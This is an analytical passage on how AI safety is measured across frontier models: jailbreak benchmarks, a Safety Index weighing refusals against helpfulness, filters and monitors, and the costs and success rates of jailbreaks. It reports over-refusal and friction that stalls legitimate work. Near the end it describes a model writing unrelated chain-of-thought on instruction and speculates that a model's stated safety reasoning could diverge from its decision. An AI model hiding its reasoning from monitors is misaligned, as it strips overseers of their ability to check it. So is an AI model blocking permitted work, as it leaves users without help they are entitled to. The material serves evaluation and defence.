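Ma and colleagues describe Grok 4.1 Fast as last or nearly last on every measure, but its jailbreak score is the second highest of the five models. Galisai and colleagues also found it more resistant than the Gemini models they tested. A model's behaviour on plain requests evidently does not reliably predict how it will respond to disguised ones.

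Gemini 3 Pro often partly complied before recognising the harm and adding a warning. This resembles the most common failure of the open reasoning models in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, so the recognition gap probably isn't limited to small research models. However, the evidence on Gemini comes from Ma and colleagues' reading of its answers, and they didn't ask it to judge the prompts separately.

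They also suggest that GPT-5.2 has learned its safety rules at the level of meaning and reasoning, and that it avoids over-refusal. The scores are consistent with both claims but can't establish either. A model that had seen more jailbreaks in training could score just as well, and none of the five standard tests measures refusals of harmless requests.

### An index that counts both kinds of error

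*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that measures both jailbreak resistance and helpfulness. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, adapted four public evaluations, including FORTRESS and OR-Bench, and added its own test of common jailbreak techniques. It limited the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and left out matters of judgement such as bias and political preference. This makes the scores easier to defend but excludes many of the ambiguous requests where careful reasoning should help most.

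The index combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones answered, and gives refusals more weight. This weighting can change which model ranks higher. In an invented example, model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 95%. With equal weights, B scores higher, 90 to 87.5. If refusals count twice as much, A scores higher, 90 to 88.3. Equal weights may suit a buyer choosing a model for a biology department, while extra weight on refusals may suit a company offering a chatbot to the public.

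Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open models locally without safety classifiers. A determined attacker would face the same conditions, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the classifier. The comparison is sensible for a buyer, but it can't show which model reasons better about harm, because a closed model's score may include refusals by a separate classifier.

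Judging by the other comparisons, more capable models aren't reliably safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted reworded prompts better than the larger Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4. In the GPT-6 family, however, the most capable model was the most robust. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from the security company F5, gave Claude Fable 5 a security score of 98.0 in August and Claude Haiku 4.5 a 97.4, although their average performance on F5's capability measure was 59.9% and 23.7%. Both security scores are so close to the top that F5's test can hardly distinguish the two models.

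### What a comparison of products can't isolate

A product's safety can depend on more than its model's reasoning, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows. Without filters, it refused only 5.8% to 10.3% of OpenAI's biology jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two most secure systems. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many forbidden requests, for less than about $14,000 against GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each.

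The contrast between the two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that filters provided much of the protection, although the tests used different attacks and OpenAI chose its prompts because they were likely to work. Some of those filters also use safety reasoning. OpenAI's monitor for biology and cybersecurity starts with a fast classifier and passes suspicious material to a second model that reasons about which rules an answer would break. A jailbreak could therefore fail because of safety reasoning outside the model under attack.

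OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from these classifiers so that the two defences would be less likely to fail on the same prompts. This separation also makes it even harder to tell from the finished product how well any single layer works.

Policies also differ. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers high risk, so the same prompt can get different answers for different users. In its published guidance, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine the range of people who might send a request, while OpenAI emphasises reasoning about specific policies. Models from both companies did well in several of these tests, but the companies' training data and filters differ too, so the results don't show that either style of reasoning was responsible.

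The scores are also hard to compare. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, argues in *GPT-5.6* that it is often impossible to tell whether a developer's score is good, because companies don't run their tests on each other's models and often change their methods between releases. OpenAI likewise cautions against comparing most scores across its system cards.

Anthropic and OpenAI once tested each other's models. According to Chronist's *Key Findings from Anthropic × OpenAI Joint Safety Evaluation*, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks relatively well, while Claude models were weaker against requests reworded in the past tense. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did better than Claude Opus 4 with it, but these are different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Chronist also notes that errors by the automated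 scorer caused some of the differences between models.

A useful comparison would test one released model with its reasoning on and off, using the same harmful and harmless prompts and no filters. OpenAI's experiment with o1-preview came close to this for jailbreaks, because it varied only the amount of reasoning, but it didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

The newest systems can still be jailbroken despite their filters. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both tested after their release in November 2026. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 13% for Astra and 44% for Neon.

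### Delay, interruptions and hidden reasoning

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intended. Extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the system that watches for unauthorised actions pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in OpenAI's API the system stops the task.

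Some checks happen while the model is writing. When a classifier detects internal activity that suggests a harmful answer, the text stops appearing until a second checker decides whether to block it. The delay probably depends on how much that checker writes, since the guard models described earlier were much faster when limited to one sentence of reasoning.

Verified access can recover some of the lost usefulness. OpenAI offers approved security professionals Daybreak Blue, a version with fewer restrictions. It raised the completion of tasks such as finding and repairing software flaws to 100% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. An identity check gives the company information that a model can't get by reasoning longer about a prompt, because an attacker can also claim to be a security professional.

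Testing the defences also takes a lot of computing power. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. That figure covers only the answers of the model under attack, not the attacking models.

OpenAI doesn't give outside users access to Astra's chain of thought. This improves security, since the company's own testers found jailbreaks more easily when they could read it. But when Astra refuses a harmless request, the user can't check whether the model misunderstood it.

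Even people who can read the reasoning may learn less from it than before. OpenAI told several models to write their chains of thought in unusual ways, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed these instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, when told not to think about a trivia question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

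OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so it may be able to hide only simple reasoning this way. Recognising an openly harmful request probably takes only simple reasoning. For such requests, a model like Astra could write a careful safety analysis that had little to do with its decision, or make the same decision without writing any analysis.
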